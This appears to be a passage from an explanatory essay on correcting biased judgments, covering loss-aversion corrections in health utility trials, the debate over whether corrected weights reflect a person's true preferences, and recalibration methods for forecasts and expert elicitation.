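| Trial | Where the bias estimate came from | What it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Bleichrodt and colleagues (2001) | Published averages | Answers to two kinds of gamble |
| van Osch and colleagues (2004) | Published averages, including *k* for money | Standard gamble |
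| van Osch and colleagues (2004) | The person's gambles on life years, two weeks apart | Time trade-off |
| Lipman and colleagues (2019) | The person's gambles on life years, same session | Time trade-off and standard gamble |
| Lipman and colleagues (2022) | The person's gambles on life years and choices about when to be ill, same interview | Time trade-off |
| Richelshagen and colleagues (2023) | The person's gambles on life years, same interview | Time trade-off |
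| Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2024) | The person's gambles on life years, same interview | Time trade-off, with and without risk |

In the personal trials, the source and target judgments both concern the length and quality of one's own life, and are usually made less than an hour apart. Only the form of the question changes. It is as if the exam board measured Ana's bias toward long essays with one kind of test on history essays, then corrected her verdicts on other history essays. Correcting her verdicts on lab reports would be a bigger step. If corrections overshoot even when the source and target are this similar, the board should expect more trouble when they differ more.

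A group's average loss aversion for money is a tolerable first guess at its average for health. The usual figure for money is 2.25. For years of life, the median was 2 among the Dutch students and 2 or 1.88 among the Dutch public, depending on the starting point, but 3.8 among the German students.

None of the trials measured a person's loss aversion for money and used it to correct that person's health values. Similar medians don't show that this would work, because the people who most hate losing money may not be the ones who most hate losing years of life. How steeply people discount money only weakly predicts how steeply they discount health, and loss aversion could be just as specific to each domain. An analyst couldn't use personal characteristics instead, since age, sex, education, income and religion didn't predict *k* in the 2022 trial.

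Researchers could run a simple, direct test by asking the same people the three linked questions about money and about years of life, repeating both sets on another day to estimate their reliability, and correlating the money results with the health results. Until someone does this with enough people, the safest correction for loss aversion in health starts from the average for health.

### Whether there is a preference to recover

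The trials assume that a person has a weight for back pain that the interview distorts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that economists aren't entitled to assume this, because even people who reasoned perfectly might choose inconsistently. For example, a customer may choose cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. The customer may know everything relevant about both and make no mistake in logic, but want cake more when they see it first. Better reasoning wouldn't help them work out which of the two desires is the real one.

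Suppose someone would give up only two of ten years of life to be rid of back pain. The formula with a *k* of 2 treats this reluctance as exaggerated and calculates what the person would have said without it. But dreading the loss of two years isn't a calculation error, and if the dread is part of what the person cares about, the corrected weight doesn't represent that person's values.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that economists can correct mistakes without believing in a perfectly rational agent inside each person. He argued that it is enough that people sometimes misjudge what serves their own ends, and that we can sometimes tell when they do. This argument works well for biases that hardly anyone would defend, such as treating a 10% risk as if it were 17%, but less well for loss aversion, which a person may stand by after thinking it over.

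Bleichrodt and colleagues made a more modest claim in 2001, proposing their formulas for cases in which an interviewer can't go back and work through the inconsistency with the person. A correction then substitutes for the person's own reconsidered answer, and one can judge it by how well it predicts that answer. By that standard, the trials of 2022 and 2023 partly failed.

Lipman and colleagues offer another defense in their policy paper, which doesn't require loss aversion to be a mistake. The weights are supposed to measure how good or bad a state of health is, so attitudes to time, risk and loss belong elsewhere in the calculation, even though they may be legitimate. Health planners already discount future years, so if the weights also contain people's personal discounting, those years are discounted twice. Similarly, planners could remove loss aversion from the weights and then, if they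 think it matters, add a premium for treatments that prevent a loss of health.

That seems the strongest reply, because it replaces a claim about the person's true self with a decision about what a number is for. The exam board can use it too. Even if Ana sincerely likes long reports, the board can decide that a mark should not reflect length. But once the board stops claiming to recover what Ana really thinks, it can't present the corrected verdict as hers. The formula can also still be wrong, since the weight of a state of health "apart from loss aversion" may depend on how the interviewer asks for it. Lipman and colleagues concede in the 2022 trial that it is debatable whether true weights exist or can be measured.

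### Forecasts, where the answer arrives

Forecasting avoids this dispute because forecasts can be checked against events, regardless of how the forecaster feels about them. If someone gives an 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 60 of them, the forecasts were too high.

The usual correction multiplies the log-odds of a forecast by a number *c* and adds a constant *a*. Platt scaling, which Afrin and Shihab applied to AI judges, has the same form. If *a* is 0 and *c* is 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%.

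*Forecast aggregation via recalibration* (Turner, Steyvers and colleagues, 2014) compared ways of applying this correction to many people's forecasts of world events. Among the methods that used one *a* and one *c* for everybody, the best corrected each forecast and then averaged the results in log-odds. Its error (Brier score) was about 27% lower than that of a simple average of the raw forecasts. A partially pooled version with personal parameters lowered the error by about 28%. It beat the simple average on 85% of the questions, compared with 86% for the version with shared parameters.

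Correction helped a great deal, but making it personal added almost nothing. As with the AI models that Ferrara and colleagues trained on bias-adjusted votes, this is probably because the shared bias matters most once many people's judgments are combined. Personal parameters could matter more for a single forecaster, but these results don't show how much.

Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by how well they answer test questions. An analyst who needs expert estimates, such as how often a type of dam will fail, first asks the experts *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The model scores them on how often the truth falls where they said it would and on how narrow their ranges are. Each expert's weight is the product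 of the two scores, and can be set to zero if the expert is badly calibrated.

Like reducing the weight of suspect votes, this method doesn't correct anyone's answer. It gives less weight to an expert whose estimates are always 20% too high, but leaves the estimates themselves unchanged.

Seed questions help predict performance on new questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reanalyzed 33 studies, setting the experts' weights with 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that combines calibration and precision. The performance-weighted forecasts were considerably more precise but somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

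The held-out questions came from the same study and field as the others, so this does not test whether the correction works on new topics. A well-known obstacle to applying it more widely is that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in the 1970s. Suppose that when a forecaster says 80%, they are right 65% of the time about elections, which they find hard, and 90% of the time about football, which they know well. A correction learned from the elections would lower their football forecasts when it should raise them. An analyst who wants to use a correction from one field in another should therefore first match the two sets of questions for difficulty, which requires at least a few known answers in the new field.
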